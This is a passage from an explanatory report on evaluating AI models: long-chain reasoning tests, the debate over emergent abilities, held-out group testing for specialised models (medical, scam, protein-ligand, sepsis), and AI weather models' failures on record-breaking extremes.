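A test can also repeat one easy step many times. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families kept the total correct for many more turns. When answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had the correct total in fewer than half the trials by turn 15.

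The models' accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, but reasoning models were not. An evaluator who measures only the first step and applies pᵏ would therefore overestimate how well models that answer directly do on longer tasks.

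Training a model to reason can matter more than making it larger. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four additions in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a similar contrast on problems that involve following chains of equivalences. On the largest problems tested, the peak error rate was over 90% for V3 and under 1% for R1. Both models are very large, so size alone was not enough.

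Some drops in accuracy don't fit the formula. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini solved every algebra problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. All seven models tested scored zero by 11 or 12 steps. The paper attributes this to errors that multiply, using 5% per step as an illustration, but that rate would still leave 54% of 12-step problems correct. A fall from 100% to zero in one step looks more like a fixed limit, perhaps on how much the model can keep track of or write.

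*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of rules such as "if A then B; if B then C". The model is told that A holds and has to say whether the last statement is true. Most models remained nearly perfect on chains of up to 128 rules, but this does not establish that small models can handle long chains, because the correct answer was always "True". A model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100% without using the rules.

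This concern is serious because models without reasoning training, including the 24B and 27B models, scored almost zero when the test added a rule that contradicts the chain, making "Indeterminate" the correct answer. The reasoning models recovered only partly. A model that always says "True" would produce the same pattern. The instructions also did not tell models to answer "Indeterminate" when rules conflict, so some may have understood the contradiction and answered differently. Removing one rule from half the chains would be a better check, because the conclusion would no longer follow.

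### Structures deeper than the training data

In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models of about 1 million parameters from scratch on strings of nested brackets, so that they would know exactly which structures were new to a model. (Both work at Fin, the maker of the Apex customer-service model.) In one task, the model must list the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. For "([]{()})", the answer is "({(".

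When all the training strings had 32 pairs of brackets and a depth of 16, the models were right on 99.8% of new strings of the same kind. On strings of the same length but other depths, they scored 0.0%. The table shows the results when the researchers trained on a range of depths and held some out. Some models learned only to give the answer, and others learned from examples that also showed the steps.

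| Depths held out of training | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| Deepest | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Shallowest | 39.6% | 21.6% |

Varied training and showing the steps both helped a great deal when the test depths lay between depths the model had seen, but neither was enough for reliable results outside that range. When the researchers replaced the steps with dots, the score on the middle depths fell to 4.3%, so the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra space.

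These models would have scored almost full marks in every case on a test drawn from the same depths as the training data. Models just as small did well on unseen depths after better training, so size did not prevent these models from learning the task. But Valle and Reid trained no large models, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger one would avoid the failure.

### The dispute over emergent capabilities

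The earlier definition of emergent capabilities comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Accuracy on tasks that need such an ability stays near the level of guessing until the model reaches a certain scale, then rises well above that level. In the paper's examples, GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers once it had 13B parameters, and writing out the steps began to help with mathematical word problems at 68B. On MMLU, models of about 10B or less did no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues warned that these sizes are not fixed and that better training data might lower them.

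In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps are a "mirage" caused by the choice of score, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The chain formula shows how this can happen when, for example, a task has 20 steps and earns a mark only if every step is right.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 20 | about 0% |
| 70% | 14 of 20 | 0.1% |
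| 90% | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 of 20 | 82% |

If accuracy at each step improves steadily with model size, the last column stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply. Someone who saw only that column would think a new ability had appeared.

A pass mark can have the same effect on a one-step task. If a hidden score improves gradually with model size, the reported result can jump from fail to pass when the score crosses the mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold, even when progress on each group is smoother.

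Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers to ignore. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this by training more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on the same collection of text. They compared the models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the correct token an average probability of about 11% (geometric mean).

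On eight of the 12 tests that Du and colleagues used, accuracy improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests, models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. For MMLU, the threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability that a model gave to the correct option, so marking answers only as right or wrong had not created it.

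This result also weakens the link between these abilities and model size. Models of different sizes did equally well when they had the same loss, and a small model can lower its loss by training on more text. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that these abilities depend on the training process as well as on scale. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used.

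Some tasks need a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, however it is scored. This is good evidence that not all thresholds are artefacts of scoring. It is less clear how often such limits matter in practice, because a model that writes out its steps uses its layers again for every token and so may need fewer of them.

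### Chance in training

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a jump in ability may also come from luck in the training run. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models differed in size and in the seed, which set their starting parameters and the order of their training data. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some runs succeeding and others failing badly. Larger models succeeded more often, and the average improved fairly smoothly with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

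The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score. Some three-layer models succeeded, although they were much smaller than the size at which most models did. So models did need a minimum size, but it was much smaller than the apparent threshold.

They also reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each 80 times on news and some MMLU questions. With one mix of data, some of the 0.5B model's runs scored nearly 0% on MMLU and the rest scored at least 25%, while the 1.5B model's runs consistently scored around 25% or better. The runs near zero scored far below guessing, so they had failed to learn the answer format. The smaller model therefore learned the format less reliably, but these scores are little evidence of how much it knew.

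*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Pythia models from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten runs learned it at both 160M and 410M, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models.

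At the same moment, the models learned certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on for its next prediction. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, it gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence of a real internal change, though in models far smaller than any a company would use. Because training runs vary by luck, one model's failure doesn't by itself show that models of that size lack an ability. This variation doesn't matter to the insurer, which is choosing one finished model.

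### Small models that gained the abilities

The lists of emergent abilities from 2022 are a poor guide to what small models can do now. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for MMLU between 70B and 280B parameters, depending on the model family. But Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 60.3% in the test of longer answer options described earlier. MMLU's questions are public, so memorisation may account for part of that score.

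Newly generated problems are better evidence. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train small models on artificial word problems. In one set, each step uses the result of the previous step, and the training problems had up to 5 steps. In the other, the model has to combine several quantities, up to 10 in training. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems before and after training.

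| Model | 11 to 18 steps | 16 to 19 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% → 27% | 0% → 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% → 87% | 10% → 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20% → 28% | 51% → 59% |

The 1B model went from failing every problem with 16 or more quantities to solving over half of them, without training on problems that long. This counts against the claim that such abilities need a large model. Fine-tuning on worked solutions worked less well and made models worse on some problems.

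Size still made a difference. After training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 90% of five-step problems. The chain formula therefore predicts 81% for ten-step problems, but the model solved only 60%. The 3B model solved 98% of five-step problems and 94% of ten-step ones, close to the predicted 96%. The smaller model's larger shortfall on problems beyond its training range is the kind of brittleness critics describe.

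The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solve most competition problems, an ability that once seemed to need scale. But they cannot use this ability reliably, and they fail the simple puzzle about friends described earlier.

The claim that small models show few emergent capabilities is therefore wrong about many of the abilities that first prompted it. It is easier to defend as a claim about the present, since at any given time there are tasks that only the strongest models can do. In late 2026 these include the newest ARC-AGI games and proofs about chains of functions. The record since 2022 gives reason to expect smaller models to learn some of them.

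### An evaluation that could decide the question

To find out whether an ability really needs scale, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose at least four sizes from one model family with the same training data and methods. Include versions of the smallest model improved by distillation and by reinforcement learning. If possible, use several training runs of each size, as Pythia provides.
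2. Generate new tasks with a program that records the correct result of every step. Use invented names and rules that do not appear in the training data, and vary the correct final answer so that a model cannot succeed by always saying the same thing.
3. Test single steps first, then tasks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Give every model enough tokens to finish, and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.
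4. Run each task many times. Record the share of whole tasks right, the share of steps right and, where the model provides it, the probability of the correct answer.
5. Compare the whole-task score with the one that the single-step accuracies predict.

If accuracy per step rises smoothly with size and predicts the whole-task scores, the jump in those scores comes from how the task is scored. If the small models do no better than guessing on single steps, even when measured by probability, they lack the ability. If distillation or reinforcement learning then gives them the ability at the same size, they needed better training. If both methods fail across several runs while larger models succeed, size is the most likely explanation, although an untried method might still work.

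Rare successes are easy to miss with too few runs. A model with 90% accuracy per step completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, so 25 attempts would very probably include a success. At 70% per step, it would need about 3,800 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 50%, about three million, so partial credit is the only practical way to see progress in weak models.

A question attempted several times should also not count as correct merely because one attempt is right. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random four times has a 68% chance of being right at least once, though its expected average score across the attempts is only 25%.

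## Testing specialised models on kinds of case left out of training

A specialised model can receive a kind of case that its training data never included. For example, a model fine-tuned on an insurer's letters might receive the first letters about a new pet policy. Whoever fine-tunes a model can test how it handles such cases by leaving one kind out of the fine-tuning data and then testing the model on it. Because the insurer chose the fine-tuning letters, it can be sure that the withheld kind was absent from that stage of training.

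### Why a random split gives too high a score

Developers often set aside a random share of their examples for testing. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 letters from 250 claims. Each claim has four nearly identical letters, because the customer copied most of the text each time. The insurer trains on a random 80% of the letters and tests on the other 200. For any test letter, the chance that the other three letters from its claim are also all in the test set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. So about 99.2% of test letters have at least one near-copy in the training data.

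Suppose the model gets 98% of letters right when it has trained on a near-copy, and 80% when it has not. The random split gives a score of 0.992 × 98% + 0.008 × 80%, or 97.9%. If the insurer instead trains on every letter from 200 claims and tests on the other 50, the score is 80%, which is the accuracy to expect on new claims. The 97.9% figure would be correct only if almost every live letter closely resembled one in the training data.

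Real collections can have the same structure. DataPhish 2025, a set of phishing and ordinary emails, contains 3,075 original messages in four versions each, one by a person and three rewritten by language models. *CyberCane* (2026), which presents a phishing detector, keeps all four versions in the same part of the data when dividing it, and does the same with exact copies and emails with very similar spelling patterns. When the test emails come from a different collection, it removes any that closely resemble a training email. A check based on spelling can still miss a paraphrase, so someone should read a sample of the closest remaining pairs.

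### How to withhold whole groups

The right grouping depends on what will be new when the model is in use.

| Group by | What the insurer could withhold |
|---|---|
| Source | All letters from one broker |
| Site | All letters handled by one regional office |
| Date | All letters after a certain month |
| Scenario | All letters reporting a death |
| Similarity | The letters least like any in the training data |

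The procedure is then as follows:

1. Put near-copies into the same group, so that no group boundary separates them.
2. Withhold one group, fine-tune the model on the rest and test it on the withheld group. Repeat this for each group, starting from the same original model.
3. Train another version that includes some examples from the withheld group, with the same total number of training examples. Test both versions on the same cases.
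4. Run the original model and a large general model on those cases too.
5. Report every group's score with its number of cases and its confidence interval.

Step 3 is necessary because a withheld group may be difficult even for a model that has trained on it. Suppose the model gets 94% of ordinary letters right but only 70% of letters reporting a death, which were left out of its training. If a version trained on some of those letters gets 82% right, leaving them out accounts for only 12 of the 24 missing points, and the other 12 remain even after training on examples.

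Evaluators should report the worst group's result and the spread between groups as well as the mean, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends for detectors of AI-generated images and video. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) left ten subject areas out of training, one at a time, and found that detectors' results varied widely between them. It gives more weight to the share of AI-written text a detector catches when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of human writing, because a detector with a good average can still be of little use at that limit.

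Buyers who can't retrain a model can't follow all these steps. They can ask the supplier which sources and dates the training data covered, then test the model on their own cases that fall outside those sources or dates.

### Small medical models in Italian

In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues fine-tuned very small language models, of 1B to 1.7B parameters, on Italian medical tasks such as finding disease names in clinical notes, filling in forms and answering exam questions. They kept six datasets out of training entirely for a withheld-group test.

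The table gives average scores out of 100. Scores for the exam questions are accuracy, and scores for the other tasks are F1, which combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of the real items it found. "Before" scores are for the original model with four solved examples in its prompt and a program that forced its answers into the right format.

| Model | Familiar datasets, before → after | Withheld datasets, before → after |
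|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3 → 59.0 | 24.1 → 35.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.2 → 59.4 | 27.6 → 31.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.8 → 63.9 | 33.2 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, not fine-tuned | 54.7 | 61.7 |

(Gemma also trained on about 400 million words of Italian medical text before its fine-tuning.)

Specialisation helped all three small models on the withheld datasets, but much less than on the familiar ones. Qwen3 1.7B beat the 32B model by 9.2 points on familiar datasets but trailed it by 22.4 on withheld ones. An evaluator who saw only the familiar results would have chosen the wrong model for a hospital whose records differ from the training data.

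Part of that reversal comes from the choice of tasks. The withheld datasets cover only exam questions and finding terms in text, and exam questions were also the large model's best task in the familiar tests. On those two tasks, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 63.3 on the familiar datasets and the 32B model averaged 66.3. In a fair comparison, the small model therefore trails by 3 points on familiar datasets and by 22 on withheld ones, which is still a large difference.

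Qwen3 1.7B was already 28.5 points behind the 32B model on the withheld datasets before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap. This suggests that the small model's deficit has more to do with size than with specialisation. But the 32B model received four solved examples in its prompt on these datasets and the fine-tuned models received none, which may account for some of the gap. Ferrazzi and colleagues also did not fine-tune the 32B model, so the results can't show whether a large specialist would have lost its advantage on unfamiliar data too.

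The withheld datasets were unfamiliar in different ways. One used a familiar task with different clinical notes, one used slightly different rules for labelling diseases, and another required the models to find cognitive symptoms, which they had never had to do before. A model that exactly follows the labelling rules it was trained on will score lower when those rules change, even if it reads the notes correctly. Anyone repeating the test should report these datasets separately.

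### Scam messages and phishing emails

Data from another organisation can serve as a withheld source. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, to label messages as scam, clean or uncertain. It got 59.0% right on a test of 300 messages from the same public sources as its training data. When a security company ran it on 59,991 messages of its own, it got 39.3% right. Llama 3.1 70B, without fine-tuning, scored 61.0% on the public collection and 59.6% on the company's messages.

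About 52% of the messages in the company's data were scams, so a program that always answered "scam" would have scored higher than BERT. Some of the drop in BERT's score may come from the different mix of labels, because its training and test sets had equal numbers of each label.

The small specialised model nearly matched the large general one on familiar data but clearly failed on unfamiliar data. We can't tell from this comparison which difference between the models was responsible, because BERT is over 600 times smaller than Llama, several years older and more narrowly trained. Topcuoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8B Llama model, which scored 55.3% on the 300 test messages. Testing that model on the company's data both with and without fine-tuning would have helped to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size.

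In a second study of fraudulent messages, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 8B to 12B parameters to recognise spam and phishing. They trained one version of each model on a single collection of company emails from the early 2000s, and another on that collection and two others. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.78 when trained and tested on the single collection, and 0.66 when trained and tested on all three. They conclude that this model cannot combine varied data. But the two scores come from different test emails, and the combined test may have been harder. Testing both versions on the same emails would show whether training on varied data made the model worse.

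The other difficulty is that one of the three collections contains only phishing, so a model could label its emails correctly by recognising the collection's style, without detecting any fraud. Each source should therefore contain both phishing and legitimate emails. The results still show that models of similar size can differ greatly after the same training, since Gemma 2 9B scored 0.91 on the combined test.

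### Separating specialisation from size

To separate the effects of size and narrow training, an evaluator needs a small and a large model, each in a general and a specialised version. The evaluator should test all four on the same familiar and withheld cases and compare how far their scores drop on the withheld cases. If the drop is larger for the specialised versions than for the general versions of the same size, narrow training is the likely cause. If it is larger for the small models than for the large ones with either kind of training, the likely cause is size. If the drop is greatest in the small specialised model alone, the two causes reinforce each other.

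Few studies include all four models, but some compare two of the same size. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, the models were given a term from a patient's record and chose its definition from five options. In the other, they judged whether a term was jargon in its context, meaning that a layperson probably wouldn't understand it.

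| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical 8B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Recognise jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The 2-point difference on definitions could be chance. The difference in recognising jargon is less likely to be, because both models answered the same 2,990 questions, and the general model alone was right on 368 of them while UltraMedical alone was right on 197. The earlier formula for paired questions gives an interval of about 4 to 7 points for this difference.

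In almost all of its 368 errors, UltraMedical called an ordinary term jargon. Llama's 197 errors were almost all the reverse. The medical training seems to have changed how readily the model answers "jargon" more than what it knows. UltraMedical caught up when Keng and Sun adjusted the weight given to certain internal parts of the model, without retraining it. The result shows that a specialised model can be worse at a task that its label suggests it should do well. It concerns only one pair of models on material from within their field, so it does not show that medical training makes models brittle elsewhere.

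*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared two 27B models and found a benefit from specialisation that depended on the information provided. The models wrote conclusions for 81 medical meta-analyses, papers that combine the results of earlier studies, working either from the title alone or with summaries of all the studies covered. Three other language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

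| Information provided | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| Title and correct summaries | 2.58 | 2.72 |
| Title and summaries with their claims reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 |

MedGemma, the medical version, had a statistically significant lead of 0.40 when it had to rely on what it had learned. When it was given the correct summaries, the lead fell to 0.14, which could be chance. People with medical or biological training rated 20 of the meta-analyses and found similar differences of 0.43 and 0.15, but with so few cases neither was significant (the interval for the 0.43 difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.1).

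Giving Gemma the summaries improved its score about twice as much as medical training did. Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of MedGemma's size, also scored 2.72 with the summaries. For a task like this, a company might gain more from supplying the right documents than from buying a specialised model, provided the documents are correct.

The reversed summaries test unusual input, and neither specialisation nor general ability helped. Every model accepted the false claims, including Gemini Flash 2.5, which scored best with correct summaries. Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability. However, a model that faithfully summarised what it was given would also score badly, so the test measures whether models check their sources for errors and reveals little about their medical knowledge.

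### Predicting how drugs bind to proteins

Withheld-group tests are also useful for models that do not work with text. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the structure formed when a protein binds a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug. Drug designers want to use them on proteins and molecules unlike those already studied. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms are, on a kind of average, less than 2 ångströms from their true positions, as *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) explains. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the size of an atom.)

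A structure published after such a model's training ended can still closely resemble one in the training data, so testing only on newer structures is not enough. Runs N' Poses, a 2025 benchmark of 2,600 protein-ligand structures, therefore groups its cases by similarity to the training data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) lists three measures of similarity that researchers use with it: the proteins' sequences, the ligands' chemical structures, and the benchmark's own similarity score. A case may be new by one measure and not by another, as when a familiar protein binds an unfamiliar ligand.

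Škrinjar and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the leading models largely memorised ligand positions from their training data. Later models still have difficulty with the least familiar cases. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared four models on 90 ligands from the least similar group, which has similarity scores below 20 out of 100. Each model made 25 predictions for each ligand, and the table counts only the one with the highest confidence.

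| Model | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 21% to 39% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 20% to 38% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 14% to 31% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 9% to 24% |

The same paper's method for combining a model's internal representations raised the number of ligands OpenDDE got correct from 14 to 22, so these figures are not a fixed limit. The intervals are wide, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

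All four models are specialised, so the comparison can't show that specialisation caused the failures. Unfamiliar structures may also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. One way to check this is to run a physics-based method, which has not learned from known structures, on every similarity group. If its accuracy falls as much as the trained models' does, difficulty explains the pattern better than unfamiliarity.

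The benchmark's history also shows how a split by date can go wrong. Scientists deposit a structure in the public database some time before the database releases it. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 structures, more than a fifth of the benchmark, because they were deposited by the end of September 2021 but released later. A training set selected by deposit date could include such a structure, which would then be wrongly counted as new in a test selected by release date. An insurer that splits its letters by date could make the same mistake if one department records when a letter was written and another records when it arrived.

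### A sepsis warning system at a new hospital

The best-known failure of this kind in medicine involved a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, built the system from the records of three American health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test on about 38,500 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

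The new hospital probably explains only part of the fall. Wong and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, and a test can give a higher AUC if it counts warnings that come after doctors have already noticed the illness. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic was revising the system. The new version used a more standard definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train the system on their own data before using it.

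In 2024, Kamran and colleagues tested the original system on a later set of Michigan patients. It did little better than guessing when they counted only the predictions it made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. As with the chest drains described earlier, the system had been using signs of treatment to find patients whom doctors had already identified. A hospital that repeats such a test should therefore use its own patients and withhold information recorded after the point when a warning would be useful.

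The sepsis system was a simple statistical model, far smaller than any language model, and its developers intended it only for sepsis. The case is good evidence that scores from a developer's own sites can mislead, but it provides no evidence on whether a larger or more general model would have done better.

### Why one withheld group is not enough

A model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset may fail on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2026), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested each on seven datasets left out of the fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on some of these datasets after fine-tuning on 128 examples from MNLI. Guessing gives 50%.

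| Model | MNLI (familiar) | SNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 89.0% | 86.8% | 74.7% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2 32B | 87.4% | 81.8% | 53.7% | 61.5% | 66.9% |
| SmolLM 3B | 93.7% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 63.4% | 68.7% |

SciTail uses science exam questions, and PAWS uses pairs of sentences with nearly the same words in a different order. An evaluator who withheld only SciTail would find OPT 30B 22 points ahead of SmolLM 3B, while one who withheld only PAWS would find SmolLM 20 points ahead. SmolLM is much newer and a tenth of the size, so the table also shows that a small model can be less brittle than a large one on some kinds of input.

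Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether doing unusually well on one dataset predicts doing unusually well on another. Plain scores can't answer this, because a model that is better at the task will tend to score higher everywhere. They therefore measured each model many times during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset from its accuracy on the familiar one. The difference between the actual and predicted accuracy is called effective robustness:

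e = s − f(s₀)

Here s is the accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset, s₀ is the accuracy on the familiar one, and f is the fitted curve. If the curve predicts 70% and the model scores 74%, the model's effective robustness is 4 percentage points. The researchers calculated effective robustness for every dataset and measured how closely the values for each pair of datasets rose and fell together.

The correlation between results on different datasets followed no general pattern and did not rise consistently with model size. When three OLMo2 models were fine-tuned on MNLI, the correlation between PAWS and RTE, a general test of the same task, was −0.99 in the 7B model, −0.93 in the 13B model and +0.29 in the 32B model. In the two smaller models, the points in training that were unusually good for one dataset were unusually bad for the other. In the largest, points that were unusually good for one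 tended slightly to be good for the other as well. Other pairs of datasets changed with model size in different ways.

Some of these correlations are probably unreliable. OLMo2 13B reached only 61.2% on the familiar data, so it had barely learned the task, and small fluctuations near chance accuracy can produce strong correlations. The reversal between SciTail and PAWS in the table is too large to be this kind of noise. The measurements also follow each model through its own training, so they can't show how well finished models' ranking on one dataset predicts their ranking on another. The study covers a single task, and some of the test sets may have been in the models' pretraining data.

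Several withheld groups are useful only if they are unfamiliar in different ways. If the insurer withheld letters from five brokers who all use the same form, it would be repeating one test. It would learn more by withholding letters from one broker, letters from a recent period and letters about a scenario such as a death, then comparing the models on each group. If the models' ranking changes between groups, the insurer has to decide which kind of unfamiliar letter it expects to receive most often, and which would do the most harm if misdirected.

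## Testing conditions more extreme than any in training: weather forecasts

A case can be of a familiar kind and still be more extreme than anything in the training data, such as a storm stronger than any on record. AI weather models are well suited to testing how models handle such cases. Developers train these specialised models from scratch on public records of past weather, so researchers know how strong the strongest storm in training was. The models' average scores are excellent, and often better than those of the physics-based models that weather services have used for decades.

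One test is to remove the strongest storms from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can forecast such storms. Another, which needs no retraining, is to score a finished model on days that broke records. However, scoring only those days can give the worse forecast the better score.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

NVIDIA's FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses its prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

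A tropical cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. For one version of the training data, the researchers removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed almost all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale, and 25% of the data. Training on less data could itself have harmed the model, so they made a control version by removing the same amount of data at random while keeping the strong cyclones. Two more versions each lacked the strong cyclones from only one ocean. The researchers trained five models on each version from different random starting parameters. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four processors, which helps to explain why such experiments are rare.

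The test cases were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All, with the full data | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| All, with 25% of the data removed at random | About the same |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None from the western Pacific | Western Pacific storms all intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
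| None from the North Atlantic | North Atlantic storms all intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, and Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in SIAM News that its lowest pressure in ERA5 was 960 hPa. The models trained without strong cyclones made 255 forecasts of Lee from slightly different starting conditions. In all of them the storm weakened at first, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. When a forecast of one of the 20 storms began after the storm had become stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

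This did not show up in the usual scores. Models trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

The models had seen such low pressures in training, because storms outside the tropics often reach them and these storms stayed in the data. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Strong cyclones from another ocean, which work the same way, did help. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, models trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as models trained on everything.

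Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law that links wind to pressure around a cyclone. Near the centre of the storm, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the models had been trained on strong cyclones. The models trained on everything still forecast the storms well, so the lack of strong cyclones in training explains the other models' failure better than their not having learned the law.

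This is strong evidence that a specialised model can fail beyond the range of its training data while its average score stays high, because the control rules out the size of the training set as the cause. Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of extreme. They expect similar models to share the weakness but did not test any.

### Scoring finished models on record-breaking days

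*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three finished AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

The researchers divided the world's land outside Antarctica into cells a quarter of a degree wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, the weather passed these limits 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. A single heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells and may last for days.

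The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but on record-breaking days HRES did better at almost every forecast length, with its largest lead a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records, and their predictions fell further short as the margin over the old record increased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

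A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) presents the finding in strong terms, quoting one of the researchers, Sebastian Engelke, as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose that, on many summer days, everything known at the time of the forecast is compatible with a range of temperatures that has a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the mean is then 36°C on each of these days. About 2.3% of the days will break the record, and if temperatures follow a bell curve, the average temperature on those days is

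μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (u − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, u is the record, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of days above the record. With z = 2, the formula gives 36 + 2 × 0.0540/0.0228, or about 40.7°C. Someone who checked only the record days would conclude that the perfect mean forecast was 4.7 degrees too low.

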